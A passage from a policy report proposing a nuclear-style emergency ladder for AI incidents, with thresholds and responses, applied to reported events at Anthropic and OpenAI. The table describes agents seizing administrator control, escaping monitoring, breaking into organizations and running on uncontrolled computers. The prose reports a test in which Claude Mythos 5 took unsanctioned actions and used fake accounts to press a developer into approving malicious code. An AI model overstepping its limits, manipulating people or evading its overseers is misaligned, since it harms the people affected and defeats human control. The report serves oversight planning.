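| 2, like an Alert | The estimate reaches 2 times | Agents gain administrator control, or staff lose monitoring of them for 30 minutes | The same | The same | Pause the affected work, tell the government, and restart only if the evaluators agree |
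| 3, like a Site Area Emergency | OPEN: no accepted test separates AI that speeds up research from AI that could run it | Agents break into another organization | 30 minutes for an event; OPEN for a capability | The safety lead, or an evaluator based at the company | Stop all AI research by agents at the company, and warn victims, governments and other developers |
| 4, like a General Emergency | OPEN: no agreed reading shows that AI can build its successors alone | Staff cannot stop the agents, or a model is running on computers they do not control | At once for an event; OPEN for a capability | The safety lead for an event; OPEN for a capability | OPEN: no agreed plan covers other developers, cloud companies and the public |

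The lower estimate of 1.3 allows for METR's error range, and 2 matches Anthropic's current threshold. The 30-minute limit is OpenAI's. Level 1 does not require a pause, so a company can tolerate some false alarms there. A mistaken declaration at Level 3 could stop most of a company's research, so an uncertain test score should not trigger it.

METR's estimate for Anthropic would already have met Level 2. For OpenAI, the events of late May would have met Level 1, and the administrator control that responders found on July 5 would have met Level 2. The tests could then have resumed on July 7 only with the evaluators' agreement. This is weak evidence for the ladder, because the ladder's event thresholds draw on the same incident.

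Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. That behavior might not have met any event threshold in the ladder, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and pressing a developer is not breaking into an organization. The safety lead would therefore need a judgement clause at every level, like the one an emergency director has.

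The open cells need different kinds of work. Repeated tests on discoveries that models have not seen could eventually supply a capability threshold for Level 3, if researchers replaced each test before models learned the answer. The time limit for a capability at Level 4 depends on how quickly AI could improve itself without people, and there are no studies of that equivalent to the NRC's accident studies. The Level 4 response does not have to wait for better measurements, so governments, developers and cloud companies could decide now who would stop which computers and who would have the authority to restart them.
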